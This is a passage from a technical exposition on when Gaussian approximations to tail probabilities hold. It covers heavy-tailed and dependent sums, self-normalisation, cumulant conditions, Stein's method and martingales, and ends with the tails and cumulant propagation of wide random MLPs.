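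When the threshold for the raw sum is below the cap M, the uncapped formula still applies because one large contribution is enough to exceed it. A threshold between (k − 1)M and kM requires at least k large contributions, so the probability of exceeding it is of the order of [n·P(X > M)]ᵏ. This probability changes smoothly near each multiple kM, where ordinary fluctuations in the other contributions determine whether k capped contributions are enough.

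For the 10,000 contributions with a = 3 in the table, the probability that the sum exceeds twelve standard deviations is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If each contribution is capped at eight standard deviations of the sum, the formula for capped contributions gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The cap reduces the probability by a factor of more than 10,000 but leaves it far above the Gaussian value of 2 × 10⁻³³.

### Where neither formula is accurate

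For power-law tails, the single-jump formula becomes valid where the Gaussian approximation stops being valid. For lighter tails, there can be a gap where neither is valid. Mikosch and Yslas list the limits for several types of tail in a table taken from Mikosch and Nagaev. The limits below are divided by √n so that they apply to the standardised sum.

| Tail of one contribution | Gaussian accurate below the order of | n × single tail accurate above the order of |
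|---|---|---|
| Power law with index a > 2 | √((a − 2) log n) | √((a − 2) log n) |
| Lognormal | log n | log n |
| exp(−y^α), α ≤ 1/2 | n^(α/(2(2−α))) | n^(α/(2(1−α))) |
| exp(−y^α), 1/2 < α < 1 | n^(1/6) | n^(α/(2(1−α))) |

For α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the two orders are 4.6 and 100 standard deviations. For α above 1/2, the larger order exceeds √n standard deviations, so the single-jump formula fails even when the deviation of the raw sum is proportional to n.

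The gap exists because, while one summand jumps, the others still fluctuate by about one standard deviation of the sum, and a favourable fluctuation reduces the jump needed. For a power law, shortening a large jump by one standard deviation hardly changes its probability. For a stretched-exponential tail, it raises the log-probability by about α·n^(α/2)·x^(α−1), which is small only if x is large compared with n^(α/(2(1−α))).

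The Gaussian with a small heavy-tailed term has the same property. In the numerical example, the most likely combination that reaches x = 10 is a jump of 8.3 and a Gaussian part of 1.7, so the true probability is about four times the probability that the jump alone exceeds 10.

Lognormal tails are a borderline case. For a sum of n standard lognormal contributions, the switch from the Gaussian approximation to the single-jump formula comes at about ½·log n standard deviations. The true tail there is about 1.65 times the single-jump formula, and the excess disappears farther out. With 10,000 contributions, the switch would be at 4.6 standard deviations, but the Gaussian approximation fails before that point. The contributions have a skewness of 6.2, which gives a correction exponent of 1.0 at 4.6 standard deviations and so multiplies the Gaussian tail by about 2.7.

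If only the logarithm of the probability matters, the gap closes. *Probabilistic proofs of large deviation results for sums of semiexponential random variables* (2020) finds the Gaussian rate below n^(α/(2(2−α))) standard deviations and the rate of a single jump above it. At the transition, the rate comes from a trade-off between the two routes, which we can calculate for Z + εY by minimising

(x − y)²/2 + (y/ε)^α

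over the part y that the jump covers. For α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the best choice is y = 0 until x reaches 7.0. It then switches abruptly to a jump of 4.6, two-thirds of the distance. The crossover is slightly earlier than the 7.4 obtained by comparing the pure routes, since a jump with some help is cheaper than a jump without any.

### Linnik's condition and the growth of cumulants

Linnik's condition requires E[exp(δ|X|^α)] to be finite for some δ > 0. With α = 1 it is Cramér's condition, and smaller values of α allow heavier tails. Döring and colleagues prove that, for a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and finite moments of every order, it is equivalent to a bound on the cumulants:

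|κⱼ| ≤ (j!)^(1/α) / Δ^(j−2) for some Δ > 0 and all j ≥ 3.

They call this bound the Statulevičius condition. A similar bound on the moments is equivalent to both.

The power 1/α comes from the moments of a stretched-exponential variable. If P(Y > y) = exp(−y^α), the m-th moment is Γ(1 + m/α), which grows roughly like (m!)^(1/α). For α = 1/2 it equals (2m)!. Conversely, we can recover Linnik's condition from the moment bound by expanding exp(δ|X|^α) in powers of δ and taking expectations. The j-th term contains E|X|^(jα)/j!, and E|X|^(jα) is at most (E|X|^j)^α because x^α is concave. The moment bound implies that (E|X|^j)^α is at most j! times a geometric factor, so the factorials cancel and the series converges for small δ.

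The equivalence is surprising for α below 1. The terms κⱼtʲ/j! can then grow faster than any geometric sequence, so the cumulant series may diverge for every t other than zero. Even so, the growth rate of its coefficients is enough to bound the tail. The inequality, due to Bentkus and Rudzkis, has the form

P(X ≥ x) ≤ C·exp(−½·[H/x² + 1/(xΔ)^α]⁻¹),

where H and Δ come from a slightly different version of the cumulant bound. For a standardised sum, Δ is proportional to √n, so the bracket combines the costs of the two routes, x² and (x√n)^α. Up to a constant factor, the exponent is the smaller of the two. The earlier example showed that each route is available, and this inequality shows that no other route is much cheaper.

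The equivalence holds only for stretched-exponential tails. The m-th moment of a standard lognormal variable is exp(m²/2), which eventually exceeds every power of m!, so no choice of α covers the lognormal. Döring and colleagues know of no corresponding cumulant condition for such distributions.

### Dividing by the root sum of squares

A different choice of denominator removes the single-jump route. The self-normalised sum is

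Tₙ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / √(X₁² + … + Xₙ²).

The denominator of Tₙ is usually close to σ√n, so Tₙ behaves much like Sₙ near the centre. But a huge summand enlarges the denominator as much as the numerator. If only k summands are non-zero, Tₙ cannot exceed √k. It therefore cannot exceed 1 with one non-zero summand, and at least 36 are required for it to reach 6.

The proof in *Self-normalized Cramér type moderate deviations for the maximum of sums* (Liu, Shao and Wang, 2013) uses an inequality that makes this precise. If Tₙ is at least x, then removing any one summand leaves a ratio of at least √(x² − 1). At x = 6 this lowers the threshold only to 5.92, where the Gaussian tail is about 1.7 times as large. Even an arbitrarily large summand can therefore help very little, and reaching x with such a summand is rarer still because the summand is itself unlikely.

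As a result, the Gaussian range depends on much weaker moment conditions. Shao proved in 1999 that if E|X|^(2+δ) is finite for some δ between 0 and 1, the ratio of the tail of Tₙ to the Gaussian tail converges to 1 for x small compared with n^(δ/(2(2+δ))). With a finite third moment, the range is n^(1/6). For an ordinary sum, a range of n^(1/6) requires Linnik's condition with α = 1/2. Jing and colleagues added a bound on the error. For identically distributed contributions with a finite third moment,

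P(Tₙ ≥ x) / (1 − Φ(x)) = 1 + O((1 + x)³·E|X|³/(σ³√n)),

for x up to n^(1/6)·σ/(E|X|³)^(1/3). The constant in the O term is the same for all distributions. They also treat contributions with different distributions, and cite an example of Shao's showing that a moment of order below 2 + δ is not enough.

Self-normalising extends the Gaussian range most for power laws. With a trillion summands and a tail index slightly above 3, the Gaussian range ends near 5.3 for the ordinary sum, while the limit for the self-normalised sum is n^(1/6) = 100.

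Self-normalisation does not remove the effect of skewness, however. Wang (2005), in *Limit Theorems for Self-normalized Large Deviation*, shows that with a finite fourth moment the leading correction factor is

exp(−κ₃x³/(3√n)), compared with exp(+κ₃x³/(6√n)) for the ordinary sum.

The exponent of the skewness correction for Tₙ has the opposite sign to the ordinary sum's and is twice as large. With σ = 1 and the denominator approximated to first order, the event Tₙ ≥ x becomes a condition on the sum of the terms X − x(X² − 1)/(2√n). The skewness of X contributes κ₃/6 to the coefficient of x³/√n, as it does for the ordinary sum. The covariance of X and X² contributes −κ₃/2, because large positive values of X also raise the denominator. The total is −κ₃/3. For 10,000 centred waiting times at x = 6, the exponent is −1.44, so the upper tail is about a quarter of the Gaussian one, whereas the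 ordinary sum's is twice the Gaussian one.

These results are used mainly in statistics. Student's t-statistic divides a sample mean by its estimated standard error, and it exceeds x exactly when Tₙ exceeds a slightly smaller threshold. For 10,000 observations, the threshold changes from 6 to 5.99. Jing and colleagues deduce that, if the third moment is finite, the Gaussian tail and a bootstrap approximation based on resampling the data are both accurate for the t-statistic up to distances small compared with n^(1/6). Earlier work on the bootstrap reached n^(1/3), but it assumed that E[exp(tX²)] is finite for some t > 0, which requires tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

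An insurer cannot use this remedy because its loss depends on total claims, not on their ratio to the root sum of squares. The total may become extreme even though the theorem shows that the ratio rarely does.

### A rare separate mode

A single jump can also decide the tail when no distribution is heavy-tailed. Let X be the sum of a standard Gaussian variable and an independent jump that equals 10 with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise. The distribution of X has a small second mode at 10, but X satisfies Cramér's condition because the jump is bounded.

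The jump adds about 0.001 to the skewness and 10⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 to the fourth cumulant. But P(X > 8) rises by a factor of more than a billion, from 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁶, because almost every jump carries X past 8.

A standardised sum of 300 differences between independent exponential waiting times also has a fourth cumulant of 0.01, but its tail at eight standard deviations is only about four times the Gaussian one. The two variables differ in their higher cumulants. For the variable with the rare jump, the j-th cumulant is close to 10^(j−6), so the sixth is about 1 and the eighth about 100.

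Correcting the Gaussian tail with the third and fourth cumulants multiplies it by about 6, which gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶. Further terms do not help, because they grow from 1.7 for the fourth cumulant to 27 for the fifth and more than 300 for the sixth.

The true tail is nearly flat over a wide range. Between six and eight standard deviations it falls by about 2 per cent, while the Gaussian tail falls by a factor of more than a million. An ordinary sample is unlikely to reveal this plateau, since 100,000 draws have a 90 per cent chance of containing no jump.

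## What replaces the number of summands when they are dependent?

When a sum has many independent summands, the higher cumulants of the standardised sum are small, which makes the Gaussian approximation and the Cramér series accurate. If the summands are dependent, or the variable isn't a sum at all, its higher cumulants may still be small, and their size can then be used in place of the number of summands, n.

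### The parameter Δ

Rudzkis, Saulis and Statulevičius, of the Lithuanian school of probability, worked with the same condition on the cumulants that guarantees convergence of the Cramér series. For a variable X with mean 0 and variance 1, it requires a number Δ such that

|κₖ(X)| ≤ (k − 2)!/Δ^(k−2) for every k ≥ 3.

Under this condition, Döring and colleagues prove that

P(X ≥ x) = (1 − Φ(x)) · exp(L(x)) · (1 + O((x + 1)/Δ)) for 0 ≤ x ≤ cΔ,

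where L is the Cramér series of X. The constant c and the constant in the O term are the same for every variable that meets the condition. This is the classical theorem with Δ in place of √n. Since L(x) is at most of order x³/Δ, the uncorrected Gaussian is accurate when x is small compared with Δ^(1/3), which is the familiar n^(1/6) when Δ is proportional to √n.

Independent contributions that satisfy Cramér's condition give a Δ proportional to √n. For n exponential waiting times, the largest possible Δ is √n/2. But the theorem also covers a Poisson count with mean λ, whose k-th cumulant after standardisation is λ^(1 − k/2), so Δ = √λ. Döring and colleagues list uses of the cumulant method for determinants of random matrices and for the number of copies of a small graph in a large random graph.

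### An effective number of summands

One often cannot verify a bound on every cumulant, but can usually check the third and fourth. For k = 3 and k = 4, the condition requires Δ² ≤ 1/κ₃² and Δ² ≤ 2/|κ₄|, where κ₃ and κ₄ are the cumulants of the standardised variable itself. This suggests using the smaller of 1/κ₃² and 1/|κ₄| as an effective number of summands. The quantity 1/κ₃² is the number of independent contributions, each with skewness 1, whose sum would be as skewed as X.

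| Standardised variable | 1/κ₃² | 1/\|κ₄\| |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fair steps | infinite | 5,000 |
| 10,000 exponential waiting times | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Claims from 10,000 policies, each with probability 1/1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Gaussian plus a jump of 10 with probability 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 100 |

For the insurance policies, the effective number of summands is the expected number of claims, 10, and the other 9,990 policies add almost nothing to the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation. Any nominal count, including the width of a neural network, can likewise overstate the effective number.

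These quantities also let us compare different distributions on one scale. For example, keeping the skewness error below ten per cent at six standard deviations requires 1/κ₃² to be at least about 130,000, whatever the distribution.

However, the effective number is only an upper limit on Δ² (up to a factor of two), so Δ can be small even when the effective number is large. The last row of the table, the rare separate mode from the previous section, is an example. Its skewness corresponds to a million summands and its fourth cumulant to a hundred, but its cumulants around the 13th are so large that no Δ above about 1.1 satisfies the condition. Its Δ² therefore corresponds to about one summand. For lognormal claims, no positive Δ satisfies the condition, even though 1/κ₃² and 1/|κ₄| both grow in proportion to the number of claims.

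### Mixed cumulants

Dependence changes the cumulants of a sum through mixed cumulants, which generalise the covariance to more than two variables. For three variables with mean 0, the mixed cumulant is the mean of their product. For four, it is the mean of the product minus the three products of pairwise covariances. A mixed cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other.

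The k-th cumulant of a sum of n contributions is the total of the mixed cumulants over all ordered selections of k contributions, with repeats allowed. If the contributions are independent, only the n selections that repeat one contribution k times can have nonzero mixed cumulants. If each contribution depends on only a few others, more selections can have nonzero mixed cumulants, but their number is still proportional to n. The standardised cumulants then shrink at the same rate as under independence, but with larger constants.

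The count of adjacent successes that Fang, Luo and Shao simulated is a convenient example. Let Xᵢ be 1 if trial i succeeds, with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The count is the sum of the products XᵢXᵢ₊₁, and neighbouring products share a trial. Each product has variance 0.0586 and a covariance of 0.0117 with each of its two neighbours, so the variance of the count is 0.0820 per product. The third cumulant per product has three parts:

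- 0.0513 from selecting the same product three times,
- 0.0615 from selections that use two neighbouring products,
- 0.0132 from selections of three consecutive products.

All other selections contain a product independent of the rest and contribute nothing. The total is 0.126, which gives a skewness of 0.138 for 1,500 trials, so 1/κ₃² is 52. A similar calculation gives a fourth cumulant of 0.0225, so 1/|κ₄| is 44. The effective number is the smaller of these two values, 44. It would be 115 if the products were independent, so sharing trials reduces it by about 60 per cent.

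### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph records which contributions may influence each other. It has one vertex for each contribution, and any two sets of contributions with no edge between them are independent. For N contributions of absolute value at most A, each linked to at most D others, Féray, Méliot and Nikeghbali proved a bound that Döring and colleagues reproduce:

|κₖ(sum)| ≤ k^(k−2) · 2NA · (2A(D + 1))^(k−1).

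The factor k^(k−2) is the number of trees on k labelled vertices. It appears because a selection matters only if its members form a connected piece of the graph. This factor grows roughly like k!, so the standardised sum satisfies the condition for some Δ.

The size of Δ depends on the variance. If linked contributions reinforce one another enough that the variance is proportional to N(D + 1), then Δ² is of order N/(D + 1). This is the natural answer when contributions come in blocks of D + 1 identical copies, because only the number of blocks, N/(D + 1), should count. If the variance is only proportional to N, the bound guarantees only that Δ² is at least of order N/(D + 1)⁴.

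These are statements about orders of magnitude. For the adjacent successes, where A = 1 and D = 2, the bound on the third cumulant is 324,000, but the true value is 189. It is safer to compute the low cumulants directly and to use the graph only to justify ignoring the high ones.

The method extends to contributions that all influence one another weakly. Each edge then carries a weight, and the largest total weight at any vertex replaces D + 1. Researchers have used these weighted graphs for the Ising model of magnetism.

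### Ratio results from Stein's method

Stein's method uses an identity instead of cumulants. A standard Gaussian variable Z satisfies E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)] for all suitable functions f. For any variable W with mean 0 and variance 1, there is a variable W* such that E[W f(W)] = E[f′(W*)] for the same functions. The closer W* is to W, the closer W is to Gaussian.

*From Stein identities to moderate deviations* turns this closeness into a statement about the tail. If W and W* can be constructed together so that they never differ by more than δ, then

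P(W ≥ x) / (1 − Φ(x)) = 1 + O((1 + x³)δ) for 0 ≤ x ≤ δ^(−1/3).

Here 1/δ plays the part of √n. A more general version replaces the companion variable by an approximate identity with two further error terms.

One application is the number of ones in the binary expansion of a random integer between 0 and n. The digits are dependent unless n + 1 is a power of two. The relevant count is k, the number of binary digits of n, which is 40 when n is a trillion, and the range of validity is k^(1/6). Another application is a sum in which a random permutation picks one entry from each row and column of a table. Here σ/c₀ replaces the square root of the number of summands, where σ is the standard deviation of the sum and c₀ is the largest absolute value in the table.

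The same paper treats the Curie–Weiss model, in which n spins take the values +1 and −1 and every pair has a slight tendency to agree, with a strength set by a parameter β. For β below 1, the total is approximately Gaussian out to order n^(1/6) standard deviations, even though no two spins are independent. But n can still be a misleading guide to the accuracy of the approximation. With no outside field, formulas in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* give a fourth cumulant of about −2/(n(1 − β)²), compared with −2/n for independent spins. At β = 0.9, 10,000 spins have about the same fourth cumulant as 100 independent ones. At six standard deviations, the leading correction then multiplies the Gaussian tail by 0.34, compared with 0.99 for 10,000 independent spins.

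Above β = 1, again with no external field, most spins have the same sign and the standardised total is close to either +1 or −1. Its fourth cumulant is about −2 and its effective number about one half, regardless of the number of spins. But given the sign of the total, its fluctuations around the corresponding value are again approximately Gaussian.

### Local dependence and the higher cumulants

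*From Stein identities to moderate deviations* assumes that W* stays within a fixed distance of W, which in practice means bounded contributions. Liu and Zhang (2021) removed this restriction in *Cramér-Type Moderate Deviations Under Local Dependence*. They require that each contribution be independent of everything outside a neighbourhood, and that the sum of the absolute values of the contributions in a slightly larger neighbourhood have an exponential moment. With neighbourhoods of fixed size, the range is n^(1/6) and the error has the same order as for independent contributions.

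Neighbourhood size matters a great deal because the error contains κ², where κ is a count of overlapping neighbourhoods. For contributions on a d-dimensional grid that are independent beyond distance m, Liu and Zhang take κ = (8m + 1)^d. In three dimensions with m = 1, κ is 729. Even without the other constants, κ²/√n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 280 billion.

These theorems treat skewness as part of the error. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, from October 2026, keeps the cumulants and multiplies the Gaussian tail by

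exp(κ₃x³/6 + (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)x⁴/24).

These are the first two terms of the Cramér series, written with the cumulants of the dependent sum itself. The proof tilts the distribution, as Cramér did. The moment generating function of a dependent sum doesn't factorise, so the proof uses a higher-order Stein identity to control the tilted distribution. For adjacent successes in 1,500 trials, skewness alone gives a ratio of 4.4 to the Gaussian tail at x = 4, and adding the fourth cumulant lowers it to 3.0. The simulated ratio, from about 90 runs, was 2.8, which is within sampling error of 3.0.

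For a bounded sequence in which terms more than m places apart are independent, the guaranteed range is n^(3/10)/(m + 1)^(6/5). This is the usual n^(3/10) with n replaced by n/(m + 1)⁴, the same conservative count that the dependency graph gave. With m = 1 this count is n/16, whereas the overlap between adjacent successes reduced the effective number of summands by a factor of only 2.6. The guaranteed range can therefore be much shorter than the actual one.

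### Martingales

In a martingale, each new increment has mean zero given everything that has happened before, but its size may depend on the past. One example is the elephant random walk, in which each step repeats or reverses a randomly chosen earlier step. (The walk becomes a martingale after a suitable rescaling.)

Fan and Shao use two small numbers in place of 1/√n. The first, ε, limits the size of single increments. The second, δ, limits how far the sum of the conditional variances, in units where the total variance is 1, strays from 1: the probability of straying by more than y must be at most of order exp(−y²/δ²). The logarithm of the ratio of tails is then at most of order

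x³(ε + δ) + (1 + x)(δ|log δ| + ε|log ε|).

If ε and δ are both of order 1/√n, the Gaussian is accurate for x small compared with n^(1/6). The bound holds for x almost up to √n, but beyond n^(1/6) it only limits the size of the discrepancy and doesn't give the correction. The logarithms come from dependence and raise the error near the centre from order 1/√n to order (log n)/√n. Results by Bolthausen imply that this can't be improved in general.

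In several dimensions the theory is less complete. Fang, Koike and Su (2026), in *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance*, couple a martingale with a Gaussian vector and bound the p-th moment of the gap between them. The gap is of order (log n)/√n if each increment's conditional variance is always at least a fixed fraction of its average variance, and the conditional variances add up to a constant. Without the lower bound on the conditional variances, their general rate is only n^(−1/6). Fan and Shao needed no such bound in one dimension, so the slower rate may be a limitation of the method.

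The next table collects the ranges, for contributions whose typical size is 1/√n.

| Dependence | Cumulants kept beyond the variance | Range of x |
|---|---|---|
| Random permutation or Curie–Weiss model | none | n^(1/6) |
| Neighbourhoods of fixed size, exponential moments | none | n^(1/6) |
| Martingale with stable conditional variance | none | n^(1/6) |
| Random permutation, bounded entries | third | n^(1/4) |
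| Bounded, independent beyond m places | third and fourth | n^(3/10)/(m + 1)^(6/5) |
| Curie–Weiss model | third and fourth | n^(3/10) |

The Curie–Weiss rows apply for β below 1, or for any β with an outside field.

### A shared random scale

All of these results need some form of averaging, so that no single source of randomness affects the whole sum. Suppose instead that every contribution is √V·Zᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians and the common variance V is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. An insurer would face something similar if all its policies were more volatile in the same years.

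The standardised sum is then Gaussian with variance V, whatever n is. Its tail is the average of two Gaussian tails,

P(Sₙ > x) = ½(1 − Φ(x/√0.5)) + ½(1 − Φ(x/√1.5)).

At two standard deviations the tail probability is only 18 per cent above the Gaussian value, but at four it is 8.6 times as large, at six about 240 times and at eight about 26,000 times. Almost all of the far tail comes from the high-variance case, where six standard deviations of the sum overall are only 4.9 standard deviations of its distribution in that case.

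The contributions are uncorrelated, so checking their correlations would not reveal the dependence, which appears in the fourth mixed cumulants. For two different contributions, each selected twice, the mixed cumulant is the variance of V, or 0.25. There are 3n(n − 1) such selections, and standardising divides their total by n², so their effect approaches 0.75 as n grows. The fourth cumulant of the standardised sum is exactly 0.75 for every n, and the effective number of summands is 1.3.

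The example also violates Fan and Shao's martingale condition. If V is fixed at the start, the sum of the conditional variances is either 0.5 or 1.5, never close to 1. Dividing the sum by √V would restore the Gaussian exactly, but for an insurer this has the same drawback as self-normalisation.

### Tsirelson's process

When the summands share a scale, the error of the Gaussian approximation grows steadily with distance, but Tsirelson, in *Moderate deviations on different scales*, constructed a sequence for which the approximation fails at intermediate distances and works again farther out. The sequence is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time), its terms are bounded and symmetric, and the correlation between terms n steps apart is at most of order exp(−n^ε) for some ε > 0.

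For any exponents 0 < u < v < 1/2, the construction gives a process whose tail probability at x = cn^γ has logarithm −x²/2 to leading order when γ is below u or above v. If γ lies between u and v, the logarithm is much smaller in size than x², so the event is far more likely than under the Gaussian approximation. Tsirelson also allows the approximation to fail on several separate intervals of γ.

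The process consists of stretches of random length, each with a random sign. The probability that the stretch covering a given moment is longer than L is exp(−L^α). In a stretch of length L, the first √L terms equal the stretch's sign times L^(−β), and the rest are zero. A stretch entirely within the n observed steps can add at most about √n to the sum, which is on the order of one standard deviation. But a stretch that begins near the end of a long quiet period may not have ended when observation stops, and its length can far exceed n.

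Such a stretch adds L^(1/2 − β), provided that √L is at most n. To move the sum by n^γ standard deviations, it needs a length of order n^((1+2γ)/(1−2β)), and the logarithm of the probability is minus that length to the power α. Comparing this with the Gaussian cost n^(2γ) shows that the long stretch is cheaper when γ is above

u = α/(2(1 − α − 2β)).

The advantage ends at v = 1/2 − 2β. A stretch that fills the whole observation period with non-zero terms must be at least about n² long, so its terms are at most about n^(−2β) in size and their sum is at most of order n^(1 − 2β). Larger deviations need more than one stretch and again arise from the ordinary accumulation of many stretches.

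With α = 5/24 and β = 1/12, for example, u is 1/6 and v is 1/3. At x = n^(1/4), the Gaussian exponent is of order n^(1/2), while the negative log-probability of a single long stretch is of order n^(3/8). The ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail therefore grows faster than any power of n.

Tsirelson's sums also obey a large-deviation principle whose rate function is close to the Gaussian one for small deviations. The Gaussian approximation can therefore fail for moderate deviations even when there is agreement near the centre and far out. The cumulants of these sums cannot satisfy the condition with Δ proportional to √n, because the theorem for Δ would then rule out this failure.

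If a dependent sum agrees with the Gaussian up to three standard deviations, that is weak evidence that it still agrees at six. Extrapolation needs a reason why no new mechanism for producing extreme values becomes important between three and six, such as a bound on all the cumulants, a limit on the range of the dependence, or control of the conditional variance.

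## Does the width of a neural network act as a number of summands?

In a wide network with random weights and few layers, the width acts roughly like a number of summands. Each neuron's input is a sum over the neurons of the previous layer, and its higher cumulants shrink as the width grows. They grow with depth, so width divided by depth is a better count than width alone. After training, the width may no longer act like a number of summands at all.

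The best-studied case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates between two operations. It multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to each entry. If a layer has n neurons with outputs X₁, …, Xₙ, the input to neuron i of the next layer is

Zᵢ = Wᵢ₁X₁ + … + WᵢₙXₙ.

The usual activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw the weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n and feed the network standard Gaussian inputs.

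In the first layer, Zᵢ is exactly Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians. In later layers the summands are ReLU outputs, which are skewed, and slightly dependent because they all come from the same inputs. The sum is still close to Gaussian because no single weight dominates (at width 256 a typical weight is about 0.09) and the covariance between two different neurons is usually only of order 1/√n.

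### Rare inputs and rare networks

This description fixes the weights and lets the inputs vary, whereas most of the theory of wide networks fixes an input and lets the weights vary. Physicists call an average over inputs for given weights "quenched" and an average over the weights "annealed". To assess a particular network, we need the quenched tail probability, which is how often that network produces an extreme output. The annealed tail probability is how often a newly drawn network produces one on a given input.

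For a ReLU network without bias terms, we can calculate the fourth cumulant over random weights exactly. Given one layer's outputs, the inputs to the next layer are independent Gaussians with a common variance, which depends on the earlier weights. The network's output is therefore a Gaussian with a random scale, like the insurance policies that were all more volatile in the same years. Each hidden layer multiplies the variance by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L hidden layers, the standardised output has zero skewness and a fourth cumulant of

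3[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1] ≈ 15L/n.

For width 256 and four hidden layers this is 0.24, which corresponds to only about four effective summands. At six standard deviations, the tail probability over random weights is more than 200 times the Gaussian value. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, the fourth cumulant doesn't shrink, and even an infinitely wide network need not be Gaussian.

Farther out, the tail over random weights gets heavier with depth, as *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova et al., 2018) showed. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) states that the tail of a neuron in layer ℓ decays at least as fast as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), up to constants. This bound is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and stretched-exponential from the third. The same paper illustrates the trend with a 100-layer ReLU network. *Bayesian neural network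 unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) later replaced the bound with a more accurate description of the tail.

The power 2/ℓ arises because the output of layer ℓ depends on a product of ℓ weight matrices. The output can grow by a factor of x if the relevant weights in each matrix grow by a factor of x^(1/ℓ). For Gaussian weights, the negative log-probability of this growth is proportional to x^(2/ℓ). It also increases with the width n, and it falls below the Gaussian value only when x reaches order √n. The heavy tails are therefore consistent with the well-known Gaussian limit, in which the width grows while x stays fixed.

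The heavy tails disappear if we fix the weights and draw the inputs from a Gaussian. A ReLU network's output grows at most in proportion to the length of its input vector, so its tail decays at least as fast as that of some Gaussian, and Cramér's condition holds at any depth. The theorem about random weights would therefore give the wrong answer for a fixed network with random inputs.

| | Weights fixed, inputs random | Input fixed, weights random |
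|---|---|---|
| What an extreme value means | a rare input | a rare network |
| First-layer distribution | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Far tail in layer ℓ (ReLU) | no heavier than some Gaussian | like exp(−x^(2/ℓ)) |
| Cramér's condition | holds at any depth | fails from the third layer |

Large-deviation theory for networks has also concentrated on random weights. Examples include *Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks*, by Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, and *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024). *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) and *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) extend this work. A large deviation principle over random weights gives the rate at which unusual networks become rarer, but not how often a particular network behaves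 abnormally.

### Cumulants for fixed weights

Wu and colleagues need the cumulants of a given network over random inputs, and they prove how fast these shrink when the activation functions are polynomials. For a single neuron in a network of fixed depth, the r-th cumulant is typically at most of order n^(1 − r/2) for even r and n^((1 − r)/2) for odd r.

The even cumulants shrink at the same rate as those of a standardised sum of n independent contributions. The odd ones shrink faster. The third, for example, is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, because the cubes of the weights have random signs and most of the skewness cancels. A typical neuron therefore resembles a sum of symmetric contributions. If only the third and fourth cumulants mattered, the Gaussian would be accurate for x small compared with n^(1/4).

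However, these results treat each cumulant separately and don't limit how fast the constants grow with r, so they don't supply the parameter Δ that would give a Cramér-type theorem for the tail. A network with polynomial activations can violate Cramér's condition even when its weights are fixed. Two layers of squaring turn a Gaussian input into a polynomial of degree four, whose tail decays only like exp(−c√x). ReLU avoids this problem, but the proof doesn't cover it.

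### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and computes approximate cumulants layer by layer up to the output, without running any input through the network. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022, and Wu and colleagues developed a version for random MLPs that can compete with sampling.

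The user chooses a maximum order K. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps every neuron's mean and the full covariance matrix. For standard Gaussian inputs, the means are zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are zero.

Multiplying by a weight matrix is the easy step, because it changes cumulants by an exact linear rule. Each new r-th cumulant is a sum of the old r-th cumulants, each multiplied by a product of r weights. For r = 2, this is the familiar rule that turns a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Computing all the new r-th cumulants takes on the order of n^(r + 1) operations.

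The activation function is harder, since the cumulants of φ(Z) depend on all the cumulants of Z. The algorithm expands φ in Hermite polynomials, the same polynomials that appear in the Edgeworth expansion, with a separate expansion for each neuron's mean and variance. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, the covariance after the activation is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!, with k = 1, 2, 3, …

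Here aₖ(i) is the k-th Hermite coefficient of φ for neuron i, which equals the mean of the k-th derivative of φ under the matching Gaussian. A longer formula adds the terms with third and higher cumulants.

For the covariance of two different neurons, we can cut the sum off early. Suppose Zᵢ and Zⱼ have variance 1 and correlation 1/16, a typical size at width 256. For ReLU, the first term gives a covariance of 0.0156, and the second adds only 0.0003. For the variance of a single neuron, the "correlation" is 1, and the terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. The first term alone gives 0.25, while the true variance is 0.34.

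Wu and colleagues solve this by also expanding powers of φ. The variance of φ(Z) is the mean of φ(Z)² minus the square of the mean of φ(Z), and for ReLU both means are one-dimensional Gaussian integrals with closed forms. They handle repeated indices in higher cumulants similarly.

A second adjustment is for odd K. With K = 3, the aim is a mean squared error of order n⁻³, but fourth cumulants with paired indices have a mean square of order n⁻², which is too large to ignore. The algorithm keeps only their total, as a single number. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the width increased.

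### Error and cost compared with sampling

At a fixed depth, the mean squared error is of order n^(−K). This is an average over random draws of the weights, so it isn't guaranteed for every network. Sampling needs about n^K inputs for the same accuracy, and each input takes about n² operations. For K of at least 3, storing the largest cumulants more compactly saves a further factor of n.

| K | Mean squared error | Cost, basic version | Cost, compact version | Cost of sampling to the same error |
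|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n⁻¹ | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | n⁻² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | n⁻³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | n⁻⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

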